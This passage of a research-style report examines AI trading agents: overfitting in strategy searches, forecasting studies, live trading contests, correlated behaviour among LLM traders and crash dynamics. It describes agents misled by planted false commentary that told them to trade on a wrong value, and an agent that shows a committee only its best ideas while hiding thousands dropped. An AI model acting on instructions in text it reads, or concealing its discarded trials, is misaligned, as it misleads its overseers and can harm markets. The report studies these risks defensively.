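SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods and SR₀ is the ratio expected from the luckiest strategy with no skill. The formula includes γ₃, which measures how lopsided the returns are, and γ₄, which reflects how often extreme returns occur, because a strategy with rare large losses can look safe for years. Φ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and 0.95 is a common pass mark.

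A strategy with five years of normally distributed monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.45 scores 0.999 if it was the only one the firm tested, but 0.5 if it was the best of 1,000. The best of 1,000 would need a ratio of about 2.3 to score 0.95.

The table shows how the standard rises with the number of strategies tried. The last column gives the months of returns that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would typically need to pass. This number is 12 × (z + 1.645)², where z is how many standard errors the luckiest strategy is above zero.

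| Independent strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio expected from luck over five years | Months needed to show a true ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 120 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 290 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 360 |

Agents worsen the problem because each idea takes them minutes instead of days. Going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 adds only 0.27 to the luckiest result, so a firm that counts its trials can adjust. The bigger danger is that nobody counts them. If an agent shows a committee its ten best ideas without reporting the 9,990 it dropped, the committee may compare them with 0.69, the figure for ten trials, when it should use 1.72, the figure for 10,000. Each time the agent revises a strategy after seeing a backtest and runs it again, it adds another trial. Many of these trials are near-copies of each other, which makes the effective number smaller and harder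 to estimate.

More people are running such searches too. Registrations for a research contest held by the hedge fund WorldQuant almost doubled in a year as AI helped more students build trading models, according to KSL's *AI use lifts participation in WorldQuant contest*.

The same problem arises in public forecasting tests. On ForecastBench, people and AI systems forecast events, and for some questions they see the market's price. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters with that price and found that 442 scored worse than if they had copied it. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. One entry, Cassi, did so well that luck alone would produce such a result only 0.4% of the time, but among 527 forecasters, about two should do that well by luck. *The copier line* argues that Cassi deserves an uncorrected test because other people had singled it out in advance.

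Test scores also depend on how a developer divides the data. Everesteer tested AI agents that rank futures contracts. In 26 of 28 runs, their scores on randomly chosen days beat their scores on a private test by more than 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Testing in date order gave smaller gaps, according to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026). Neighbouring days tend to be alike, so Tuesday is an easy test for an agent tuned on Monday and Wednesday.

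A firm can avoid most of this problem by freezing the winning strategy and running it on new data. The new test counts as a single trial, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 32 months of new returns to pass, instead of 290 months in the original test. A strategy with a ratio of 2 needs about 8 months, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 130. Even after 32 months, half of the strategies with a ratio of 1 would still fail, and it would take 74 months to give one an 80% chance of passing. Few firms will keep the same AI model for even 32 months, and each replacement makes the old record less relevant.

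### Merger forecasts and the facts they missed

Forecasts of separate events can provide evidence of skill faster than monthly returns can. Suppose a rival offers $60 a share for Harrow Pumps, and its share price rises from $50 to $58. A fund that buys at $58 gains $2 a share if the deal closes and loses $8 if it collapses and the price returns to $50. The $58 price therefore implies an 80% chance that the deal closes, or (58 − 50) ÷ (60 − 50). A fund that correctly puts the chance at 95% can expect to make $1.50 a share.

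*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha et al., 2026) describes the system that Robinson attributes to Balyasny. Twelve research agents analyze merger agreements, shareholder lists and past deals. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o further trained on 1,244 earlier deals then turns their notes into probabilities. The team tested the system on 404 large deals announced from February to December 2025. The models' training data ended before February, and the system used documents published before each forecast.

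They graded its forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the deal succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so lower is better. About 84% of deals closed as announced, so the team weighted the results to make good and bad outcomes count equally. The system scored 0.151. The market's odds scored 0.199 even after a statistical correction, and a conventional machine-learning model scored 0.186. General-purpose models that read the same notes scored between 0.201 and 0.259, so none beat the market's odds. The newer GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than the GPT-4o model the team started from.

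This is good evidence that a specialised AI can find information that the price does not reflect. However, half of the score depends on only about 58 bad outcomes, and the team trained the system on extra copies of failed deals, which helps on a score that gives failures so much weight. Without those copies it scored 0.170, still better than the market. The test was a careful backtest, and Jajal and colleagues report no trading profits. But a sample of 404 deals is much better than the small question sets in some forecasting contests. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, with 50 questions, a clearly noisier forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

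The system's worst mistakes show how it can be confidently wrong. GPT-5 sorted the 100 largest by cause. In 60, its notes lacked an important fact or had it wrong or out of date. In 20, the system had the fact but gave it too little weight, and in 17 it saw the right risks but chose the wrong probability. Three came from shocks that nobody could have foreseen, and none came from an invented fact.

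In one case, the system gave a deal a 98% chance of going through, but it failed. The system's notes left out the terms of the offer, including the condition that owners of two-thirds of the shares had to accept. With a 98% estimate, the fund in the Harrow example would expect to make $1.80 a share and might buy heavily. It would then lose $8 a share when the deal failed. A manager asked to approve the trade would find no flaw in the reasoning from the facts given.

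Web search would have filled some of these gaps, but the team had switched it off because search results can leak later news into a backtest. This precaution caused some of the factual errors, so a live version with web access might do better.

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster answers a wider range of questions. According to Jajal and colleagues' summary of the firm's 2025 report, it matched expert human forecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than prices on heavily traded prediction markets. Combining the AI's forecast with the market price gave better forecasts than the price alone. That last result matters most to an investor, because an AI only has to add information that the price lacks.

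Bridgewater's chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, said that its AI fund was earning "unique alpha that is uncorrelated to what our humans do", according to AI Street's *Bridgewater CEO*. By the end of November 2026 the fund had 29 months of returns, close to the number needed to confirm a Sharpe ratio of 1.

### Contests with real money

In October 2025, the American AI lab Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six models each received $10,000 and traded cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days without human help. Every model had the same instructions and market data but no news, and could use up to 20 times leverage. Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. Together, the six models lost 28% of their combined starting money.

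Neither the gains nor the losses prove much about skill. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from 17 days of trading has a standard error of about 4.6. Midway through, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025) simulated random trading in the same assets, and about 10% of the runs did as well as the leader. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one does that well is nearly half. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 said it had expected none of the models to do well and warned that early successes might be luck.

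The next season began in November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares in four parallel contests, starting each contest with $10,000 apiece. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the total $320,000. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 35% gain in a contest where models could see their rivals' results, but it returned 12% over all four contests. Grok made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418. Qwen had won the first season with only 43 trades. Sina also reports that small changes in the wording of instructions greatly changed how often models traded and how much risk they took. A firm that tests one prompt and deploys another may therefore not have tested the system it is using.

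Other contests had similar results. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them, and the median model made money in only two. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models on live markets for 50 days and found that models with high general rankings did not necessarily trade better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that an agent's design affected results more than its underlying model did. If that holds, a contest in which every model gets a bare prompt is weak evidence of how the same model would perform at a hedge fund with better data and execution. Flat Circle's author, Jim Moran, told Bloomberg that these agents should do better there.

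The contests are also out of date. Both Alpha Arena seasons used models from 2025, whose makers have since released much stronger ones. Nof1 plans to add web search and longer reasoning in its second full season, which had not started by late November 2026.

### Signs of real ability

Mannix (2026) reports in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* that AI models' progress in mathematics means they can plausibly help with quantitative research. But a model that is excellent at research can still trade poorly. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that LLMs are good at research and at choosing tools, but misjudge how much each piece of information matters, trade too often and get the size of their positions wrong.

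AI models do better on narrower tasks. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts and up to ten web searches, then asks them about earnings. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT got the direction right 68% of the time, the best result so far. That figure should be compared with a baseline higher than 50%, because US companies beat analysts' forecasts more often than they miss them, and a forecaster who always predicted a beat might also score well above 50%.

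AI seems to have improved quickly at general forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in each of the four quarters to mid-2025, although one of those leads was small enough to be luck. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events.

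If true, that result would be hard to attribute to luck, even over only seven months, because at fair odds no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying its money 57,000 times. But the claim rests on one founder's account, and people whose AI lost the $35 have less reason to talk about it. A method that finds mispriced bets in small markets may also fail with a hedge fund's money, because large orders would move the prices. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, which Astral Codex Ten notes could be luck.

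Public evidence may also miss the best systems. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at Coatue, has not yet seen a lasting edge in any AI trading bot he tracks. He expects that when such strategies start to work, their owners will keep quiet about them for a while.

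## Why AI traders may act alike

A fund can test whether its own AI has skill, but it can't learn from that test what happens when fifty rivals run similar AI. One fund can sell 40,000 Harrow shares over a day without much trouble, but if fifty funds each try to sell that many on the same morning, they need buyers for 2 million shares.

### Herding, crowding and sharing

Correlated behaviour is the tendency of separate traders or models to act in the same direction at the same time. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

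- Herding: a trader copies others instead of following her own information. Her research favours Harrow, but she sells because everyone else is selling.
- Crowding: many funds hold the same positions. They may have bought Harrow for different reasons and never looked at each other's trades.
- Shared models: funds put their questions to the same AI model, or to models that reason in much the same way.
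- Shared information: traders read the same news. If the news is false, they make the same mistake even if one uses Claude, another uses Gemini and a third uses neither.

*Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) acknowledges that crowding is slightly paradoxical, because every purchase is also somebody's sale. A group of similar funds can crowd into Harrow even though the whole market cannot, and this becomes dangerous when they all want to sell.

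### August 2007

During the week of August 6, 2007, several quantitative hedge funds suffered unprecedented losses. These funds used models to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short. Many kept the two sides roughly equal in value to offset general market moves.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that the trouble began when at least one large fund of this kind quickly closed its positions. The speed suggested a forced sale, perhaps because a lender had demanded more collateral. To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted. Suppose this makes the first group fall by 3% and the second rise by 3%. Another fund with $100 million of capital holds $400 million of the same shares and $400 million of the same short positions. It loses $12 million on each side, a total of 24% of its capital,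 although the average share price has not changed. The real episode similarly hurt one style of investing and left the market index largely unharmed.

In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used simulated portfolios and transaction records to work out when the unwinding happened. They found a brief unwinding on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the opening bell to 1 p.m. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which lost money that week but was profitable before and after. They took this as a sign that market makers suddenly began withdrawing capital on August 8.

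The funds did not publish their trades, so the explanation for their losses is inferred from a hedge fund database and simulations. That explanation does not depend on advanced AI, since the simulated portfolios used five simple measures, such as a company's book value compared with its share price. Funds that test the same accounting data tend to find the same signals, even if they don't watch each other. *Trading with the Crowd* (2021) later found significant crowding in US shares around other simple signals, including momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising.

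### The argument in four steps

In a speech in Milan on November 16, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that traders could react alike to news if they rely on the same few AI models, which have learned from much of the same data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A flaw that the models share, or manipulated information, could then disrupt markets more widely. Barr had already warned in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025).

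Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) connects the speech with a Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. They pointed to cyberattacks, complex financing of AI and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slow, so the 87% doesn't measure concern about AI traders acting alike.

For the harm Barr describes to come from AI models acting alike, four things have to be true together:

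1. Many firms use similar models.
2. The models respond to the same event in similar ways.
3. The responses become trades at about the same time.
4. The trades are large relative to liquidity.

Suppose 100 funds each own 40,000 Harrow shares, and 60 of them use similar models. Harrow issues a profit warning, and 40 of the 60 models recommend selling. Ten of those 40 funds sell that morning, while the others wait for a meeting or decide to hold. The market then has to absorb 400,000 shares, rather than the 4 million it would if all 100 funds sold. That is easy if 5 million Harrow shares trade on a normal day, and very hard if only 200,000 do.

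Funds differ in their data, mandates and prompts, and most have people who review what the AI produces. The table, which is based on reasoning rather than measurement, shows where each difference should weaken the argument that AI traders may act alike.

| Step | Private data | Different mandates | Different prompts | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms use similar models | Helps only if the firm trains its own model on the data | No help | No help | No help |
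| Models respond alike | Helps if rivals lack the data | Helps if the funds want different things from a share | Helps if the prompts set different strategies | No help |
| Trades coincide | Little help | Helps if some funds trade daily and others monthly | Helps if the prompts set different horizons | Helps if people approve each trade |
| Trades are large relative to liquidity | Little help | Helps if some funds buy what others sell | Little help | Helps if managers cut the size |

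Decent but indirect evidence suggests that firms use similar models. ExodusPoint, Man Group and Millennium have all worked with Anthropic or its models. Even a firm that trains its own model may not end up with a very different one. Bridgewater, for example, started from Qwen, which any rival can download. However, two funds that write code with the same model won't necessarily buy the same shares. Sharing a supplier also creates a separate risk that one outage could stop several funds at once.

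Private data should make the models' answers differ. If only one fund has satellite pictures of Harrow's yard, its model can reach a conclusion that the others can't. However, funds buy much of their data from outside. Bridgewater's Vault draws on 135 external sources, and rivals can presumably buy from many of them too. Different mandates also help keep funds from trading alike. If a model warns about next month's sales, a fund that trades on monthly forecasts sells Harrow, but a fund that holds it for its dividend may ignore the warning.

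The Alpha Arena contest, in which six AI models traded real money, provides a little evidence on whether such models trade alike. All six had the same instructions and market data, but their returns ranged from a 22% gain to a 63% loss, so they cannot all have held the same positions in the same sizes. Some may still have bought and sold on the same days.

Timing is probably the weakest step in the argument for now. FMSB believed in early 2026 that nobody used generative AI directly in trading, and Barr said in November that firms did not yet widely use it for autonomous trading. If fifty managers each receive an AI's recommendation to sell Harrow, some will act within the hour, some the next day and some never. Signals that a committee has already approved, like AlphaGPT's, avoid this delay because ordinary code can trade on them. If ten funds use order backlogs as a signal, all ten can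 start trading on the day Harrow publishes its accounts.

The size of the trades is hard to judge from outside. Funds whose stated strategy uses AI for trading signals held about $12 billion in 2024, which is a small share of the whole market but large compared with one company's shares. A tenth of 1% of that $12 billion is $12 million, enough to buy 240,000 Harrow shares. In the earlier example, sellers were offering only 10,000. Forced selling and falling liquidity can make the same orders more damaging.

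### More capable models agreed more

Researchers have mostly studied whether models respond alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether models respond more alike as they improve. Andrew Lo, who worked on the August 2007 research, is a co-author.

Some agreement among traders is harmless. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, every sensible trader should buy, and their orders move the price towards $120. Ross and colleagues call this part of a trader's action corrective. They asked whether models also agree in the rest of their actions, such as how they react to a recent price trend or an analyst's opinion.

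The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then fitted a straight line to each model's actions to remove the part that the gap explained, and measured how closely the remaining actions moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

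The leftover actions were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher capability scores. The team measured capability by MMLU-Pro, an exam of knowledge and reasoning, and separately by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Capability and a shared supplier together explained 58% of the variation between pairs with the exam scores and 48% with the voting scores. Capability seems to account for nearly all of that, because sharing a supplier made no detectable difference. Two strong models from different companies were more alike than two weak models from the same one. If this holds more widely, a fund that switches from Anthropic to Google may gain less independence than it expects.

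Ross and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. Strong models may learn the same features because their training data overlap, or training on people's preferences may push them towards the same style of answer. The paper cites earlier research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, chance alone would give about 33%.

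The result is less certain than the statistics suggest. Each model appears in 6 of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can shift more than a quarter of the data. The team's test treated the 21 pairs as independent, although they came from only seven models. The paper lists eight models, most of them small, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is well behind the best models of late 2026. The two capability measures also disagree sharply about gpt-5.4-nano, which ranks third on votes and seventh on the exam.

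Weak models may also answer less consistently, and that noise alone would lower their correlation with other models. The team removed only the part of each action explained by the price gap, so if strong models all reacted sensibly to the same analyst's opinion, their shared reaction would still count as leftover agreement.

### Why adding more models stops helping

Correlation matters because it limits how far mistakes cancel out. If N models have leftover actions with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance of their average is:

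Var = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of models, N, grows, because independent mistakes offset each other. The second term, which Ross and colleagues call the floor, does not contain N, so adding models cannot reduce it.

In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table compares groups of such models with groups of models whose leftover actions are independent.

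| Number of models | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

A hundred correlated models therefore diversify no better than about two independent ones. The standard deviation of their joint error is 31% lower than a single model's, while a hundred independent models would reduce it by 90%.

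The team checked the formula only for groups of two to eight models, drawn at random from its own, so the figure for a hundred is an extrapolation. The formula also weights every model equally. If one fund trades ten times as much as each of the others, its model matters ten times as much, and the market is even less diversified than the table suggests.

The experiment also does not show whether the floor rises with capability. A better model might agree more with others but make smaller mistakes, and the floor is the correlation ρ multiplied by the error variance σ². If ρ rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while σ² halved from 0.02 to 0.01, the floor would fall from 0.008 to 0.006. Ross and colleagues report a rising correlation but only a single figure for the variance.

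### When the shared information is false

The team simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset to see how correlated trading affects prices. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. LLM agents traded alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it.

Each run used copies of a single model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The agents saw a slightly noisy estimate of the true value, and the price followed that value more closely when there were more of them. With only LLM agents in the market, the average gap between the price and the true value was about $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap because it placed the smallest orders for a given mispricing.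 Acting alike made the price more accurate here because the agents were all trading toward roughly the true value.

The team then added eight market comments to what every agent read in each round. When the comments were general and conflicting, the price still followed the value better than with noise traders alone. In another version, the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high according to all eight comments. An agent that believed this would value a $120 asset at between $84 and $96, so it would sell at $100 when it should buy.

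In a market made up entirely of LLM agents, the pricing error was then five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was mixed, but when it was false, 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

This is good evidence that copies of a model can fail together when someone gives them the same false story, but much weaker evidence about real markets, which have many assets and traders who can profit from correcting a mistake. Besides spreading a rumour, the commentary told agents to trade on the lower estimate, and no source contradicted it. Noise traders are an unusual comparison because they read nothing and so cannot be misled. The experiment had no human traders, who might also have sold if all eight commentators had told them to.

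Each market run used only one model, so the runs show the danger of shared information and identical copies. They do not test whether a market that mixed Claude, Gemini and GPT agents would have corrected itself.

### Less herding than people

AI agents seem less inclined than people to follow a crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) used AI agents to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Traders act in turn and can see what earlier traders did, and a market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

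Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four AI models from 2024 and early 2025. In one version of the game, traders should always follow their hints. The models planned to buy on a good hint and sell on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, the price reacts slowly, so copying earlier traders can be profitable. The models still planned to follow their hints in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. Across the game, the models planned the same trade whatever their hint in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

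This independence was partly a mistake. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales. An agent planned to buy even if its hint was bad, reasoning that a bad hint still left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, which made it worth 30 on average. This ignored the fact that the earlier sellers probably had bad hints too. Based on both the price and a bad hint, the asset was worth about 7, so the agent should have planned to sell.

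A fund would want to correct this error. Hansen and Lee told the models when copying others would maximise expected profit. The models then herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, up from none, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The low rate of herding in ordinary models is therefore a poor guide to how often models that a fund has tuned for profit would herd.

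More importantly, agents can avoid herding and still act alike. In this experiment, the computer drew each trader's hint separately, so traders who followed their own hints often acted differently. But if fifty funds get their view of Harrow from similar models given the same accounts, each could follow its own analysis and all fifty could still sell. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this risk out of their study, so their finding does not contradict that of Ross and colleagues.

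One variation did produce a shared error without any copying. When red marked the good hint and green the bad one, the reverse of the usual Western convention, every copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad hints and selling on good ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, was unaffected, so more advanced models may avoid some shared mistakes, even if the mistakes they still make are more correlated.

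Markets of AI agents also formed weaker bubbles than markets of people. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a classic experiment in which human traders tend to push an asset's price far above its value before it crashes. The asset pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 0.7, and cash earns 5% interest, so the asset is worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05, or 14. After 30 rounds of trading, the organisers buy back every share for 14.

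In the human markets, the average price was typically about 21 away from that value. With 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was about 0.7 away, and even with GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models, it was about 5 away. The copies also used less varied strategies than people, but with Claude this did no harm because the agents agreed on the right price. That price takes a single division to work out, but Harrow's value depends on future sales and interest rates, so similar models could settle just as firmly on a wrong answer.

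Mixing models did not guarantee a stable price either. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four copies of each of the six models, and one market still formed a bubble, though it peaked lower than the bubbles in the human markets. The models are now old, and three markets are too few to tell how often mixed markets would form bubbles.

### What the instructions decide

Funds that rent the same model can still tell it to follow different strategies. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulated a stock exchange and used prompts to give LLM agents different strategies. Some were value investors, which bought what looked cheap, while others were momentum traders or market makers. The agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost money.

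This supports the idea that different prompts lead to different trades. When Harrow's price falls, a value agent may buy from a momentum agent running on the same model. But prompts have this effect only if they change the strategy. Hansen and Lee told their agents to act as a professional trader, a robo-adviser or a typical human driven partly by greed and fear, and the agents' decisions hardly changed.

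Following instructions can also keep agents on the same side of the market for longer. People who are losing money on a strategy tend to give up at different times, some after a bad week and others after a bad year. Agents with similar instructions might all continue until someone changes their prompts. Lopez-Lira suggests that agents built on similar models might also respond alike to certain market conditions, which could make markets less stable.

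His results also suggest that the agents that sold in the false-commentary experiment may have done so because they followed instructions in the text, not because they believed the eight commentators. The damage to the price would be the same, but the remedy would be different. A firm could train its agent to treat news as evidence and take orders only from the firm.

### Project Logos

In June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden said that authorities should prepare for autonomous agents that amplify market volatility by behaving in correlated ways, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *BoE*. The Bank of England is now preparing its own test with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, using a simulated market whose portfolio managers are LLM agents.

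BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a comparison between these agents and managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will watch how the agents interpret information, divide their money between assets and respond to limits over time, to find out which conditions make the agents' decisions more or less alike. BIS's poster for the project says they will also study amplification under stress and ways to change the agents' behaviour. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had posted no results.

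Comparing LLM managers with rule-based ones is useful because August 2007 showed that simple strategies can also lead funds into the same trades. If LLM managers sell together as often as rule-based managers do, AI has not made the problem worse. But a simulation cannot show how many real funds ask similar models the same question on the same day.

*Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* looked for crowding by checking whether market-wide orders moved with the signals certain funds were presumably following. A regulator could use order data in a similar way to test whether traders are following the same AI model. It could ask a popular model every morning which shares to buy, then check whether the day's orders lean the same way. A match would not prove that the model had caused the orders, since traders could be reacting to the same news as the model. The regulator would also have to look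 at days when the model's answer differed from what one would expect from the news alone.

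## How AI selling could turn a shock into a crash

If fifty funds sell Harrow on the same morning and plenty of buyers are waiting, the price dips and recovers. The sales become dangerous when they cause further sales.

### How one sale leads to the next

The feedback has six steps:

1. A shock arrives. Harrow's largest customer cancels its orders, or a false report says so.
2. Many traders, or many AI agents, send similar sell orders.
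3. Buyers withdraw. Market makers who don't know why the price is falling offer to buy fewer shares at lower prices, or stop quoting.
4. Price impact grows, so each new order moves the price further.
5. The lower price triggers margin calls, in which lenders demand more collateral from funds that have borrowed.
6. Funds that can't pay sell shares, which drives away more buyers.

In the earlier leverage example, funds that hold $400 million of shares at a leverage of four must sell $60 million of them after a 5% fall in prices. If that sale lowers prices by another 2.5%, and each later fall is also half the one before, the falls add up to 10%.

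Now suppose buyers have withdrawn and the same $60 million sale lowers prices by 5%. Each fall is then as large as the last, and the selling continues until the funds run out of shares or new buyers appear. In general, if each fall is a fraction g of the one before, with g below 1, an initial shock of size s grows to a total fall of s ÷ (1 − g). At g = 0.5 the shock doubles, and at g = 0.8 it grows fivefold. The formula slightly overstates the total fall, because the funds own fewer shares after each round.

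AI agents that sell when prices fall would raise g. So would AI market makers that all stopped quoting at the same moment.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

US markets went through most of these steps in about half an hour on May 6, 2010, without any LLMs. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The times and sizes below come mostly from the report by the SEC and the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the phases between 2:32 and 2:45.

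| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts an automated sale of 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, which trade in fractions of a second, help to absorb the sales |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The high-frequency traders sell what they have bought |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
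| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier level |

The mutual fund group's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, they raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, and the algorithm sold faster. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so an algorithm selling a fixed share of volume would have sold nearly eight times as fast.

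Meanwhile, orders to buy E-minis shrank from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million at 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A $58 million sale would then have used up all the waiting orders, compared with about 1% of them that morning.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in 23 minutes. The Dow Jones index of large US companies dropped nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

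The closest thing to a margin call in the official account is the stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share once its price falls to a set level. Many small investors had placed such orders, and some reached the market when hardly any buyers were left for those shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

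Kirilenko and colleagues had records that linked each trade to an account, which are strong evidence of who traded and when. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last buy orders at each price ahead of slower sellers. The official report drew partly on an early version of their paper, so the two accounts are not independent.

### What published trading agents lack

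Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, examined whether LLM agents could cause or deepen such a crash. They first rated 15 trading agents from academic papers against a checklist called FARSIGHT. Four of its nine ratings cover whether an agent can spot market stress early, react quickly, contain its losses and recover. The other five cover security, including whether the agent checks the news it uses.

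No design earned full credit on any of the four stress ratings, and 39 of the 60 scores were zero. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the LLM, and TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. No design both recorded where its news came from and required a second source before acting.

Seven of the 15 teams have released their code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the LLM. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a number the model writes in its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its code contains neither.

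These are research prototypes, and none of the seven releases can send an order to a broker. The missing limits become dangerous when somebody connects the code to a brokerage account, as users of TradingAgents might. More than 100,000 people have bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much of the code review after seeing the researchers' own ratings, which may have influenced its judgement, but a separate automated search also found no code that places orders.

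### How three models react to bad news

Wang and Saxena then tested three small models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model faced 108 market situations three times. In each situation, it held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and could buy, sell or hold. The price had moved by between −6% and +6% in five minutes, and the position was either new or losing 3%. Half the situations included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

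When the headline appeared, Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in 100%. They sold all or nearly all of their shares each time.

Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money. So Luna might help to start a crash but would not deepen one already under way, while DeepSeek could do both.

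The test shows that three models from different companies would usually make the same choice and sell everything at once. Selling 300 shares on a report of accounting trouble is defensible, since a small investor can get out cheaply and buy back later if the report is false. The test had no human comparison group, so it does not show that the models are more gullible than people.

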